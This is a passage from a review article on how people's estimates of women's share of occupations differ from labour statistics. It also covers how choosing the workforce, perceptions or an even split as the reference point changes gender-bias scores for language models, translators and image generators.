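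Many occupations also change too slowly for a delay to matter much. In *Bound by Tradition*, an economics paper on gender norms and occupational choice, Irmert (2026) plots women's share of selected occupations in four countries and finds it remarkably stable over several decades. Delay is a more plausible explanation for jobs such as pharmacist and veterinarian, which women entered in large numbers.

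### Slanted text and pictures

Few people consult labour statistics, so what they read and see may shape their idea of who does a job. If so, their estimates should be wrong in the same direction as that material. If books and films show too few women in a job, people should underestimate the share of women in it, whether the true share is 10% or 90%.

Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, studied how often writers mention gender with a job. People seldom mention a banana's colour when it is yellow, but usually do when it is blue. Writers might likewise specify "female carpenter" and "male nurse" but write only "carpenter" for a man and "nurse" for a woman. Ju and colleagues searched about 119 billion words from the discussion site Reddit and 3 billion from Wikipedia for mentions of 37 occupations, and compared the results with American labour statistics.

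Ju and colleagues found little sign of the pattern they had expected from the banana example. A job's gender imbalance had almost no correlation with how often writers mentioned gender (0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia). On Reddit, writers mentioned gender more often for jobs with a higher share of women. The correlation was 0.49, but with only 37 occupations, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. The pattern held for both "female" and "male", so writers were more likely to specify either gender for a nurse than for a carpenter. Ju and colleagues suggest that people see jobs done mostly by women as more gendered.

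The study suggests that readers can't rely on writers to point out the exceptions, so a carpenter mentioned without a gendered adjective could be a woman, though many readers will take her for a man. The counts don't show how many of the carpenters in the texts were women, because they leave out names and pronouns, and the researchers didn't test what readers believed.

German job titles usually indicate gender, which makes it easier to count women and men. Fruehwirth and three colleagues (2026) analysed 820 German language and mathematics textbooks approved for Bavarian schools between 1960 and 2017. They counted masculine and feminine titles in two fields, one covering health care, early education and domestic work, and the other covering science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

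| Field | Feminine titles, 1960–1975 | Feminine titles, 2006–2017 | Women in the German workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care, early education and domestic work | 12.2% | 23.1% | 77% (health and social work only) |
| STEM | 0.0% | 9.1% | 17% |

In the mathematics books, the feminine share of STEM job titles barely changed, from 1.4% in the earliest period to 1.0% in the latest. The word for a male engineer appeared 711 times in the language textbooks alone, while the word for a female engineer appeared 22 times across all the books and years.

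The real imbalance in the books may be smaller than the researchers found, because they counted every word like the German masculine "Lehrer" as male. "Lehrer" can mean a male teacher or a teacher of either sex. Counting characters instead of words avoids some of this problem. Fruehwirth and colleagues cite a 2024 study of nine textbooks from five European countries in which only 22% of the characters with an occupation were female.

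Textbooks like these could contribute to underestimates of the share of women in nursing or teaching, but they can't explain overestimates in carpentry, because they also show too few women in male-dominated fields. People evidently don't take the books literally. A reader who did would think women were a minority in health care, but respondents in ten countries thought 62% of nurses were women.

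The evidence for images is more direct. In *Online Images Amplify Gender Bias* (2024), Guilbeault and colleagues examined 3,495 occupations and other social categories in more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. The images linked categories to one gender more strongly than text from the same platforms did, for both male and female categories. In an experiment, participants who searched Google for images of occupations held more strongly gendered beliefs afterwards than those who searched for written descriptions.

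In *Age and Gender Distortion in Online Media and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and colleagues (2025) found that women looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos, although American census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. In an experiment with 459 participants, searching for images of occupations strengthened the belief that women in those occupations are younger. People could hardly have learned this from the workforce, so the experiment is good evidence that pictures can create a false belief.

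If images make jobs look more one-sided than they are, people who learned from them should overestimate the gender imbalance, but survey respondents underestimate it. Images may strengthen the association between a job and a gender while people still give cautious percentages in surveys. Text and pictures from AI systems could have the same effect as they become more common.

First-hand knowledge of a field doesn't necessarily correct such impressions, as the British surgeons' estimates for surgery showed. *The misperception of Asian subgroup representation in STEM* found that even Americans with advanced STEM degrees misjudged how many people from different Asian groups work in STEM.

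### From jobs to beliefs about women and men

The division of labour between women and men may also affect what people believe about the sexes in general. According to *social role theory*, people see women care for children more often than they see men do it, assume that the work takes warmth, and conclude that women are warm.

Eagly and Steffen (1984), in *Gender Stereotypes Stem From the Distribution of Women and Men*, tested this with 240 people at an American university. Each participant read a short description of an average woman or man and rated that person's traits from 1 to 5. Some descriptions said the person worked full-time, others said the person cared for a home and children, and others gave no occupation.

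| Description | Communal traits: woman | Communal traits: man | Agentic traits: woman | Agentic traits: man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No occupation | 3.81 | 3.03 | 3.00 | 3.46 |
| Employee | 3.31 | 3.39 | 3.69 | 3.40 |
| Homemaker | 4.22 | 4.11 | 3.02 | 2.90 |

When participants were not told what a person did, they followed the usual stereotypes and rated the woman as more communal and the man as more agentic. When they knew the person's role, they rated women and men as almost equally communal, and male homemakers as about as warm as female ones. Participants who thought the average woman was more likely to have a job also rated her as more agentic.

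Participants rated employed women as more agentic than employed men, which the theory doesn't predict. In a later experiment, Eagly and Steffen could explain this reasonably well by the belief that women had more choice about whether to work. They had less success with the related idea that women seem communal because they hold lower-status jobs, since people with low-status job titles did not seem more communal than people with high-status ones.

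Koenig and Eagly (2014), in *Evidence for the Social Role Theory of Stereotype Content*, extended the theory to other groups, including Hispanics, the rich and high school dropouts. They asked people which jobs each group held more often than others did. The answers were fairly accurate. People named jobs such as teacher, secretary and nurse for White women, who made up 77% of workers in their typical jobs, compared with 38% of all employed people.

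Participants then rated the traits of the groups and of the jobs. Across three samples, the correlation between a group's traits and those of its typical jobs was 0.71 to 0.73 for communal traits and 0.87 to 0.90 for agency and competence. When Koenig and Eagly paired the groups with random jobs, the correlations were close to zero. In another experiment, they described groups whose typical jobs would change, and participants expected the groups' traits to change accordingly.

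These studies are about beliefs about groups of people, so they don't directly explain why estimates for a job are wrong, but they suggest one way it could happen. Someone who has learned from nurses and teachers that women are caring might use that belief to guess who does an unfamiliar job. Their estimate of the share of women would be too high for a caring job that mostly men do, and too low for a technical job that mostly women do. It would be fairly accurate for most other jobs, because the traits associated with a job usually match the gender of most people who do it. Testing this would require trait ratings and estimates of the share of women for the same jobs, along with a measure of how well respondents know those jobs.

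### From beliefs to jobs

Beliefs about a job can also affect who does it. Irmert studied whether people avoid jobs that are typical of the other sex in their parents' country of origin. She compared people who were born and live in the same country but whose parents came from different ones. Fewer than 5% of nurses in Poland are men, compared with about 20% in Italy. If ideas about nursing pass from parents to children, a man of Polish descent should be less likely to become a nurse than a man of Italian descent living in the same country.

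She used survey data on 20,598 children of immigrants in Europe and Swedish registers covering about 201,000. For men, the two datasets agreed. When the share of women in an occupation was 10 percentage points higher in their country of ancestry, men were about 4% less likely to work in it in the European data and about 7% less likely in the Swedish data. These are relative changes. In the European data, the average chance of working in any one of the 130 occupations was about 1%, so a 4% fall takes it to 0.96%.

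Women showed no such tendency to follow the norm. The effect was close to zero in the European data. In Sweden, women if anything went against the norm, as they were about 2% less likely to choose an occupation for every 10 percentage point increase in its share of women in their country of ancestry. Among men, the effect came mainly from those without a university degree and from occupations in which women made up more than 70% of workers in the country of ancestry.

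Irmert used the share of women in the country of ancestry as a stand-in for the norm and didn't measure what the parents or children believed. That share might also reflect other things that parents pass on. The results held when she controlled for parents' occupations and for wages in the country of ancestry, which makes two alternative explanations less likely.

She also ran an experiment in Italy and Poland in which participants judged fictional nurses and engineers. They rated male nurses as less ambitious and less suited to the job than female nurses, and expected other people to do the same. Women in engineering faced no comparable penalty. This supports her interpretation that men avoid some jobs because of how others will see them.

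Irmert cites a field experiment in which raising the perceived share of men in a female-dominated job was not enough to make more men apply. Beliefs about what suits men may therefore affect their decision to apply more than beliefs about how many men do the job. Correcting people's estimates of the share of women and men in an occupation may do little to change the actual share.

### A shared cause

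If beliefs and the workforce influence each other, a correlation between perceived and actual shares doesn't show how people form their estimates. Gygax and colleagues argue that both shares may have the same causes. Parents, schools and the media might teach that a job suits men, which would discourage women from entering it and lead people to guess that few women do it. Those guesses would be fairly accurate even if nobody had ever observed the workforce.

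They think it unlikely that respondents went as far as ignoring their instructions and reporting how they think things should be. Compression doesn't show how people formed their estimates, because they could observe the workforce correctly and then compress their answers, or could absorb a general idea of which jobs are men's and turn it into a cautious percentage.

Comparing countries would help show whether people's estimates come from shared ideas about an occupation or from observing who does it. In Irmert's survey data, women made up less than 40% of doctors in Austria and Italy and more than 80% in Latvia and Lithuania. If people's estimates for doctors differed by much less than that, they would seem to rely on ideas common to all four countries. If the estimates differed as widely as the workforces, observation would be a more likely explanation, though national norms could still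 differ too. Researchers could rule out the influence of those norms by inventing a job, showing participants its workers and varying the share of women among them, much as Kardosh and colleagues did with faces.

| Mechanism | Predicted pattern of errors | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compression in estimating any proportion | Too high for small shares of women, too low for large ones | Strong for other groups; fits the average estimates for jobs but not waiters |
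| Salience of the rarer sex | Mostly the same, but estimates can pass 50% | Experiments with faces; none with occupations |
| Delay | Estimates resemble an older workforce; largest errors where change was fastest | No direct test; British doctors' estimates point the other way |
| Exposure to text and images | Errors follow the slant of the material | Slant well documented; image searches change beliefs, but the effect on estimated shares is unclear |
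| Guessing from traits | Errors where a job's apparent traits don't match its workforce | People infer traits from roles; no direct test of guesses about workforces |
| Shared norms | Estimates track the workforce even without observation of it | Indirect support from men's choice of occupation; no test that separates norms from observation |

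## How the choice of reference point changes an AI bias score

In a hypothetical job, 60% of the workers are women, but people estimate their share at 35%. A tester asks a language model for many stories about someone who does this job, and the model writes "she" in half of them and "he" in the other half. The stories have 10 percentage points too few women if the reference point is the actual workforce, 15 points too many if it is people's estimate, and the right share if it is an even split.

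The bias score measured against the workforce differs by 25 points from the score measured against perceptions because the actual and perceived shares differ by 25 points. The difference would be the same if the model wrote "she" in every story, or in none. The tester also has to choose a formula, and some errors affect the score under one formula but not under another.

### Levels and order

The simplest formula is the *average deviation*. The tester subtracts the reference share of women from the share in the model's output for each job, then averages the differences:

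average deviation = sum of (output share − reference share) ÷ number of jobs

Chen and colleagues calculated the average signed difference using shares of men. It measures levels, and its sign shows the direction of the error, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. Averaging the differences without their signs prevents this but no longer shows the direction.

*Kendall's tau* measures order. It takes every possible pair of jobs and checks whether the model and the reference agree on which of the two has more women:

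tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means that two rankings have the same order, −1 that one reverses the other, and 0 that they are unrelated. *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a tau of 0.66 in a comparison with American labour statistics. Leaving ties aside, 83% of the pairs were therefore in the same order.

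The table applies these measures to four invented models and three invented jobs, in which women make up 10%, 50% and 90% of the workers.

| Share of "she" for the three jobs | Average deviation | Average without signs | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 80%, 95% | +28 points | 28 points | 1 |
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 0 | 53 points | −1 |
| 0%, 50%, 100% | 0 | 7 points | 1 |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 27 points | No order to compare |

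The model in the second row reverses the workforce's gender pattern but still has a perfect average deviation. Tau is perfect for the model in the first row, even though that model turns a job with 10% women into one with 60%, and tau also doesn't reflect the exaggeration in the third row. Because Chen and colleagues reported both measures, they could find that language models write too many women and still rank the jobs in a familiar order.

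Changing the reference point also affects the two measures differently. Switching from labour statistics to converted stereotype ratings moved every model's average deviation in that study by the same 5.4 points, so the models' order from most to fewest women could not change. The same kind of switch can raise tau for one model and lower it for another. Tau can't be used with an even split, because every job then has the same reference share and there is no order to match.

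Some rankings also leave out which sex is in the majority. *MineTheGap* (2025), which presents a method for finding biases in image generators, checks its bias score by ranking occupations and comparing the result with American data. Its reference list puts hairdressers, 92.4% of whom are women, between groundskeepers, 93.8% of whom are men, and carpet installers, 92.3% of whom are men. The list therefore ranks jobs only by how one-sided they are. If a generator drew 92.4% of hairdressers as men, hairdressers would keep the same place in the ranking.

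*Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far one distribution is from another. With *r* for the reference shares and *o* for the output shares, the version for two genders is

divergence = *r*(women) × log[*r*(women) ÷ *o*(women)] + *r*(men) × log[*r*(men) ÷ *o*(men)].

The score is zero when the shares match and positive otherwise, so it measures levels but doesn't show whether the output has too many women or too few.

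Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, proposed a measure that keeps the direction. They call it GRAPE, short for Gender Ratio Probabilities, and define it for each gender as

GRAPE = (output share − reference share) ÷ reference share.

A score of 1 for men means that the system produces masculine forms twice as often as the reference would lead one to expect. For the invented job from the beginning of the section, the measures come out like this:

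| Reference point | Deviation for women | Divergence | GRAPE, women | GRAPE, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce (60% women) | −10 points | 0.020 | −0.17 | +0.25 |
| Perceptions (35% women) | +15 points | 0.046 | +0.43 | −0.23 |
| Even split (50% women) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Divergence also changes when the two distributions are swapped. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) puts the reference first, as in the formula above. *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Bas, 2024) puts the model's output first. Suppose a model writes "she" half the time for a job with 5% women. The divergence is 0.49 with the reference first and 0.83 with the output first. If a model instead writes "she" 5% of the time for a job with 50% women, the figures are 0.83 and 0.49. Putting the reference first therefore gives a worse score to a model that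 nearly leaves one sex out of a mixed job than to one that treats a one-sided job as evenly mixed. Putting the output first does the opposite, so scores from the two studies are not comparable even when the models and the reference data are the same.

Bas also used different lists of jobs for different reference points, with 404 entries for perceptions and 316 for labour statistics. If a model appears closer to the statistics, that may be partly because the statistics list was easier.

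With GRAPE, the choice of reference point can reverse a comparison. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues had six systems translate 9,805 short English texts into French and Greek. Each text mentioned a worker without giving the person's gender, and the translation usually had to supply one. These are Google Translate's scores for masculine forms:

| Reference point | French | Greek |
|---|---|---|
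| Even split | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Workforce | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Google Translate leaned more towards men in Greek when compared with an even split, but more towards men in French when compared with the workforce. The scores imply that men made up about 51% of the French workforce reference and 57% of the Greek one, so the workforce comparison counts fewer of the Greek masculine forms as bias. However, well over 95% of the forms were masculine in both languages, and a reader would hardly notice the difference between them. French and Greek speakers also use masculine forms for people whose gender they don't know, so a masculine form doesn't always mean that the worker is a man.

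### Google Translate in April 2020

Farkas and Németh wanted a score suited to a translator that has to choose one pronoun. Their score is

B = (E − E0) ÷ E0.

E is the share of workers for whom the chosen pronoun would be wrong. E0 is the lowest possible value of that share, which comes from choosing the majority's pronoun. Google Translate used "he" for a statistician, which was wrong for the 73% of Hungarian statisticians who were women, while "she" would have been wrong for 27%. The score is (0.73 − 0.27) ÷ 0.27, or 1.7. If Google Translate had used "she", E would have equaled E0 and the score would have been 0.

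The score grows very quickly as a job becomes more one-sided, because E0 is in the denominator. This is what happens when a translator writes "he" for a job done mostly by women:

| Share of women | Score for "he" |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 |
| 73% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 8 |
| 98% | 48 |
| 99% | 98 |

The highest score in the audit was 173.44, which implies that only about 0.57% of workers in that job were of the sex Google Translate chose. The score reasonably treats "he" for a midwife as a worse guess than "he" for a statistician, but a job with 99% women scores twice as high as one with 98%, although the pronoun is wrong for almost the same share of workers. One such job can outweigh dozens of others in an average. A small error in the census figure would also change the score greatly, and the score would be infinite for a job recorded as having no men.

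GRAPE has the same weakness when the reference is the workforce. In the statistician example, it gives "he" a score of (1 − 0.27) ÷ 0.27, or 2.7, exactly one more than B. In France, more than 90% of administrative and specialised secretaries were women in 2023, but most of the systems that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested used masculine forms for them over 80% of the time. These figures give a score above 7.

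Both scores use workforce data, but they reward different behaviour. A translator with a perfect B writes "she" for every statistician in Hungary. By GRAPE, it is biased, because 27% of those statisticians are men. A translator that wrote "he" at random 27% of the time would be unbiased by GRAPE, but it would choose the wrong pronoun for 39% of statisticians instead of 27%. A translator therefore has to exaggerate the workforce's gender imbalance to make the fewest errors. The preprint called a translator with the fewest errors "optimal", while the title of the 2022 published version uses the more cautious "real-world oriented".

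Google Translate wrote "he" for 79% of the 742 occupations in the audit. A pronoun counted as wrong if it was that of the minority gender in the occupation. By this measure, 35% of the pronouns were wrong according to the Hungarian census and 44% according to American data. The two figures aren't a clean comparison between countries, because the Hungarian one counts job titles and the American one counts the smaller set of categories with usable data.

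The Hungarian survey provided a third standard, people's ratings of 100 jobs. Google Translate's pronoun was wrong for 30 of these jobs when judged against the census, but for only 20 when judged against the ratings. These counts suggest, but do not establish, that the translations followed people's perceptions more closely than the actual workforce.

But a translator that mostly writes "he" will tend to agree with any standard that labels most jobs masculine, and people rated 66 of the 100 jobs that way. Google Translate wrote "he" for half of the 34 jobs they rated feminine and "she" for only 3 of those they rated masculine. If the list was as balanced as intended, with 50 jobs done mostly by men and 50 mostly by women, the census results can also be worked out:

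| Group of jobs | "He" | "She" |
|---|---|---|
| Rated masculine (66) | 63 | 3 |
| Rated feminine (34) | 17 | 17 |
| Mostly men in the census (50, assumed) | 50 | 0 |
| Mostly women in the census (50, assumed) | 30 | 20 |

The last two rows follow from the totals. With 20 uses of "she" and 50 jobs done mostly by women, at least 30 of those jobs must have received "he". Since there were only 30 errors in total, every "she" went to a job done mostly by women.

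A program that always wrote "he" would have been wrong for 34 jobs by the ratings and 50 by the census. This gap of 16 errors is larger than Google Translate's gap of 10, even though such a program would use no information about the jobs or how people perceive them. Google Translate made about 40% fewer errors than this program by either standard. It wrote "she" for only 20 jobs, agreeing with the census on all of them and with the ratings on 17.

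These results depend on how balanced the list really was. If it had only 44 jobs done mostly by women, three uses of "she" would have been wrong by the census, the same number as by the ratings. With fewer than 44, "she" would have fitted the ratings better. The overall error rates can't show whether "she" fitted the census or the ratings better unless we also know how many of the jobs were done mostly by women.

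The same counts are weak evidence that people's perceptions of jobs affected the translations. If the list was balanced, Google Translate wrote "she" for at least half of the mostly female jobs that people rated feminine, but for no more than 3 in 16 of those they rated masculine. However, the jobs rated feminine probably have more women in them, so the translations may reflect that difference (95% versus 60% women, for example) rather than how people see the work. Testing this would require comparing jobs with similar shares of women but different ratings.

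### Turning shares into labels

Farkas and Németh reduced each job's share of women to a label, "mostly women" or "mostly men", when they counted a pronoun as right or wrong. Other researchers do the same with different cut-offs. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), a study of which applicants' names language models favour for a job, divides occupations at 50% women. In *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023) count a job as balanced if 45% to 55% of its workers are women. Shrestha and Srinivasan use the same range for balanced jobs, but they call a job male-dominated if it has at most 30% women and female-dominated if it has at least 70%, and they leave out jobs that fall between these groups.

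Applied to the American figures for 2025, these rules give different labels to the same jobs:

| Occupation | Share of women | Cut at 50% | Touileb and colleagues | Shrestha and Srinivasan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 3.5% | Male | Male | Male |
| Lawyers | 42.9% | Male | Male | Left out |
| Retail salespersons | 47.0% | Male | Balanced | Balanced |
| Photographers | 50.7% | Female | Balanced | Balanced |
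| Accountants and auditors | 59.1% | Female | Female | Left out |

If occupations are classified as male or female by a single cutoff at 50% women, photographers count as female by less than one percentage point, which is well within the error of a survey that reaches few of them. A program that writes "he" for photographers is then scored as just as wrong as one that writes "he" for preschool teachers. Leaving out occupations near 50% avoids this problem, but it also removes many of those for which a program's choice of gender is hardest to predict.

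Labelling an occupation by its majority gender also hides exaggeration. If women are 59.1% of accountants and a model makes every accountant a woman, the label is still correct. This case is realistic, since *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found that two of four language models gave every worker in a typical occupation the same gender.

A model can also score well without distinguishing between jobs. Touileb and colleagues gave each model a descriptive score, the percentage of jobs for which its label matched official data, and a normative score, the percentage for which its output was balanced. On American data, two versions of the language model RoBERTa had descriptive scores of 42.81%, just below the 43.29% of one version of another model, BERT. A larger version of BERT reached 48.88%. All of RoBERTa's correct answers were for jobs done mostly by women, and its normative scores were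 below 0.4%.

A model can produce this pattern only by favouring feminine words for nearly every job. Its descriptive score is then the percentage of jobs on the list that are female-dominated. RoBERTa's score fell to 34.56% with British data, which labelled fewer jobs as female-dominated, although the model presumably still favoured feminine words. A tester can detect this by comparing a model's score with that of a program that always gives the same answer, as with "he" in the Google Translate audit.

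If a model uses a label more or less often than it appears in the reference data, some errors are unavoidable. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, half of the 30 occupations with American data had a male majority and half had a female majority. GPT-3.5 preferred female names for 23 of them, so at least eight of its labels had to be wrong, however well it ranked the jobs.

### Agreement with the workforce as a goal

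Most tests of language models have treated any departure from equal treatment as bias. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Different Bias Under Different Criteria*, proposed adding a criterion based on facts. In one of their tests, a model reads a sentence with two occupations and a pronoun that could refer to either, and it can pick one of the occupations or answer "unknown". For each occupation, they subtract how often the model picks it with one gender of pronoun from how often it does so with the other. They then calculate three scores:

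- *Balance* is the average size of these differences, ignoring their signs, and is 0 when gender makes no difference.
- *Refusal* is the share of "unknown" answers.
- *Statistical alignment* is the slope of a line relating the differences to the actual gender shares. Its ideal value is 2, because the shares run from 0 to 1 and the differences from −1 to 1.

A model can't be ideal on both balance and alignment unless the workforce itself is evenly split. For a job with 90% women, perfect alignment requires a difference of 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, and perfect balance requires 0. Two of the models illustrate how far apart the verdicts can be:

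| Model | Balance (ideal 0) | "Unknown" answers | Alignment (ideal 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.574 | 0.1% | 2.098 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.070 | 48.9% | 0.091 |

The Llama model is the least biased in the study by balance, and GPT-4o mini comes closest to the ideal slope. But the Llama model scores well on balance partly because of its refusals. A model that always answered "unknown" would have a balance of exactly 0, so the score doesn't distinguish even-handed answers from refusals. The slope can also miss bias, since adding the same amount to every occupation's difference would leave it unchanged.

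Ko and colleagues also asked 58 people to choose the least objectionable answer from an occupation with a high share of women, one with a low share and "not sure". Participants chose "not sure" only about a quarter of the time, and their other choices gave an alignment of 1.414. Ko and colleagues concluded that people tend to prefer answers in line with the real workforce. The survey doesn't fully support this conclusion, because jobs with many women are mostly jobs that people see as women's, so choices that followed stereotypes would also have produced a positive slope. A better test would offer jobs where the stereotype doesn't match the actual share of women, such as waiting tables in Britain.

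Shrestha and Srinivasan define bias as deviation from whatever distribution the user wants. They found no bias in a small Llama model when they compared it with an even split (an average divergence of 0.0004), but a notable amount when they compared it with American labour data (0.123).

Both numbers come from a model that gave nearly the same answer for every job. If its output is always close to 50%, its distance from the workforce depends almost entirely on how segregated the workforce is. For a job with 10% women, an output of 50% would give a score of 0.18 in the paper's version of the formula, which halves the divergence. The model's average score was 0.199 for male-dominated jobs, and its score for balanced jobs was 0.001. The bias score would therefore shrink if American women and men were spread more evenly across occupations, even if the model stayed the same.

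The method may also partly explain the nearly even output. Shrestha and Srinivasan compared how well the model predicted whole sentences that differed in a gendered word, such as "man" or "woman". When Chen and colleagues had a Llama model of the same version and size write stories, the share of men was on average 20 percentage points below their share of the workforce. A model can therefore give nearly even results when it rates sentences but skewed results when it writes them, whatever the reference point.

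### Arguments for and against each standard

The case for using workforce data as the reference point is that bias should mean being wrong about something. *Picturing Perceptions* (2026), which describes tools for measuring bias in people and machines, uses American nurses as an example. About 87% of them are women, so someone who pictures a nurse as a woman may be well informed. A measure with no outside reference could classify that person as biased and miss someone who mistakenly believes that nursing is evenly split. Shrestha and Srinivasan add that a model that doesn't match reality is more likely to mislead its users.

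This argument is strongest when a user asks for a fact, such as how many nurses are men. A story about one nurse is not a claim about nurses in general. A thousand stories might still give readers a false impression, but then researchers would need to measure that impression. Shrestha and Srinivasan also appeal to health care, where sex and age can affect a patient's risk of disease, but the gender of a fictional engineer has no comparable consequence.

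One moral objection to using the actual workforce as the reference point is that it is partly a product of unequal treatment. Shrestha and Srinivasan acknowledge this and recommend justifying the choice case by case. Bas warns that matching the statistics could perpetuate stereotypes. If what people read affects which jobs they consider, a system that reproduces today's shares of women and men may help preserve them.

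A bias score measured against the workforce also depends on which job categories are used for comparison. *Newer Is Not Fairer* gives the share of women among American cleaners as 46%, an average of about 29% for janitors and building cleaners and about 89% for maids and housekeepers. If an image generator makes 20% of its cleaners women, that is 26 percentage points below the average, 9 below the share for janitors and building cleaners, and 69 below the share for maids and housekeepers. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* compares "scientist" with all life, physical and social science occupations, a group that includes people few would call scientists.

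The score also depends on which country's workforce is used as the reference. *BAFIS* (2026), a study of image generators with English and German prompts, found no more bias than in German labour statistics, whereas earlier research had found more bias than in American statistics. Part of this difference may come from the models and prompts. Someone who writes in English could be in Britain, India or the United States, and a system usually has no information about which workforce applies.

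Perceptions are more useful for explaining a system's output than for judging it. If a model makes the same mistakes as people, it may have learned them from what people write. It would be odd to want a model to repeat the mistake about waiters, although readers might find the result more natural. Perceptions also depend on who answered and when, and some of the ratings AI researchers use date from 1975 or 2003.

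People's estimates are also an awkward standard for a model's percentages, because they are compressed toward the middle. For a job with 5% women, the British data predict an estimate of about 27%. A model that writes "she" 30% of the time is then 3 points from perceptions and 25 from the workforce, while a model that never writes "she" is 27 points from perceptions and 5 from the workforce. The first model would seem to follow stereotypes and the second the facts, but they may differ only in how often they choose the less common gender. It is fairer to compare how occupations rank, because compression doesn't change their order.

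An even split needs no labour statistics, doesn't go out of date and doesn't treat the results of past discrimination as a target. It suits material meant to show that a job is open to everyone, such as pictures for a careers brochure. But it can misrepresent who does the job now. Evenly split pictures of carpenters, for example, would not show that women are 3.1% of American carpenters.

An even split can also mean either half women across all occupations or half women within each one. A model that always makes nurses women and engineers men could produce 50% women overall, even though every job is entirely one gender. Applying GRAPE or the measures of Touileb and colleagues to each job separately can detect this, but a total for all occupations can't. A translator that always gives one pronoun for a job title can't reach parity within that job, because its output is either 0% or 100% women.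 Farkas and Németh rejected an even split as their reference point.

Some researchers accept more than one standard. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) asks a model for a love story about a nurse without specifying the nurse's gender. It considers a balanced set of stories desirable, "or at least" one that tracks the real world. For nurses, that would allow any share of women from half to nearly nine in ten. This range rules out a model that always makes the nurse a woman, but it rules out little else.

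### Assuming no gender

A system can sometimes avoid the choice by not guessing. In Ko and colleagues' test, the pronoun could refer to either worker, so "unknown" was the only answer the sentence supported. GPT-4o mini almost never gave it. Its excellent alignment score means that its unnecessary guesses followed the actual shares of women and men in each occupation.

In English, a translator can write "they" for the Hungarian "ő" without adding a gender that the original leaves out. This is harder in French and Greek because the job title itself often has a gender. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues found that the translations kept the gender open in fewer than 15% of cases on average. Some commercial systems instead offer a translation for every combination of genders, but the number of translations doubles with each person whose gender is unknown, so a paragraph about five people could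 need 32.

Gender-neutral translations also make bias harder to measure. GRAPE leaves them out because there is no workforce figure to compare them with. A system that wrote "they" 90% of the time and "he" 10% of the time would therefore get the same score as one that always wrote "he", though most readers would consider the first system far less biased.

*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* extends the idea of an even split beyond women and men. Its score for occupations measures how close a model comes to using every group of pronouns equally often, including newer ones such as "xe" and "ze". By the published formula, a model that always wrote "he" would score about 0.1 out of 1, and one that used "he" and "she" equally often would score about 0.6. To score 1, a model would have to use "xe" as often as "she". The score leaves out "they" because models use it so often that it would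 dominate the results. A model therefore gets no credit for the most common way of leaving a worker's gender open.

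## Whether AI outputs follow stereotypes or the workforce

Three studies compared language models' outputs with both workforce data and people's perceptions of jobs. The outputs were closer to perceptions in two studies and to workforce data in the third. The researchers gave the models different tasks and scored the answers differently, so the findings disagree less than they appear to.

### Three studies with both reference points

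Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, tested four unnamed models released that year. They gave the models sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. Either answer is possible. The sentences covered 15 pairs of jobs, each with one job that people see as male and one they see as female. The models were 6.8 times more likely to choose a stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose a stereotypically male one when it was "he". Only 5% of the models' answers mentioned the ambiguity.

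The models could handle the grammar. When the sentence gave names, as in "Mary, the doctor", they matched the pronoun to the right person at least 97% of the time, even when the doctor was a woman and the nurse a man. They followed stereotypes when nothing else in the sentence showed who the pronoun referred to.

Kotek and colleagues compared how often the models chose each job with Kennison and Trofe's ratings and with American labour statistics. The models' choices for "he" correlated more strongly with the ratings (Kendall's tau of 0.67) than with the statistics (0.50). For "she", the correlations were 0.49 and 0.46, and with only 30 jobs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

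The design also favoured the ratings because Kotek and colleagues had used them to pick the jobs. The two jobs in each pair were therefore sure to be far apart in the ratings, but not necessarily in their actual share of women. Whether the models chose a job also depended on the job it was paired with. For example, "teacher" was paired with "high school principal", and the models might have linked "teacher" with "she" less often if the other job had been "receptionist".

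Chen and colleagues asked ten models to write the opening of a story about someone in a given job, including the main character's full name, and inferred the character's gender from the name. Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations. Women typically made up between 65% and a little over 80% of a model's characters. Across the models, women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five.

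The table shows the results for half of the models. The last two columns give the average difference, in percentage points, between the share of men in the stories and the share in each reference.

| Model | Tau, workforce | Tau, ratings | Difference from workforce | Difference from converted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.70 | −20.0 | −25.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.62 | 0.72 | −17.2 | −22.6 |
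| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.57 | −19.0 | −24.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.46 | −17.5 | −22.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.64 | −19.5 | −24.9 |

All ten models ranked the jobs more like the ratings than like the workforce, but the difference was modest. Averaged over the ten models, tau was 0.65 with the ratings and 0.56 with the workforce. Leaving ties aside, this means a model put about 82% of all pairs of jobs in the same order as the ratings and about 78% in the same order as the workforce. The ten results are weaker evidence than ten independent tests would be, because every model ranked the same jobs and was compared with the same two reference lists. A flaw in either list would affect all ten results in much the same way.

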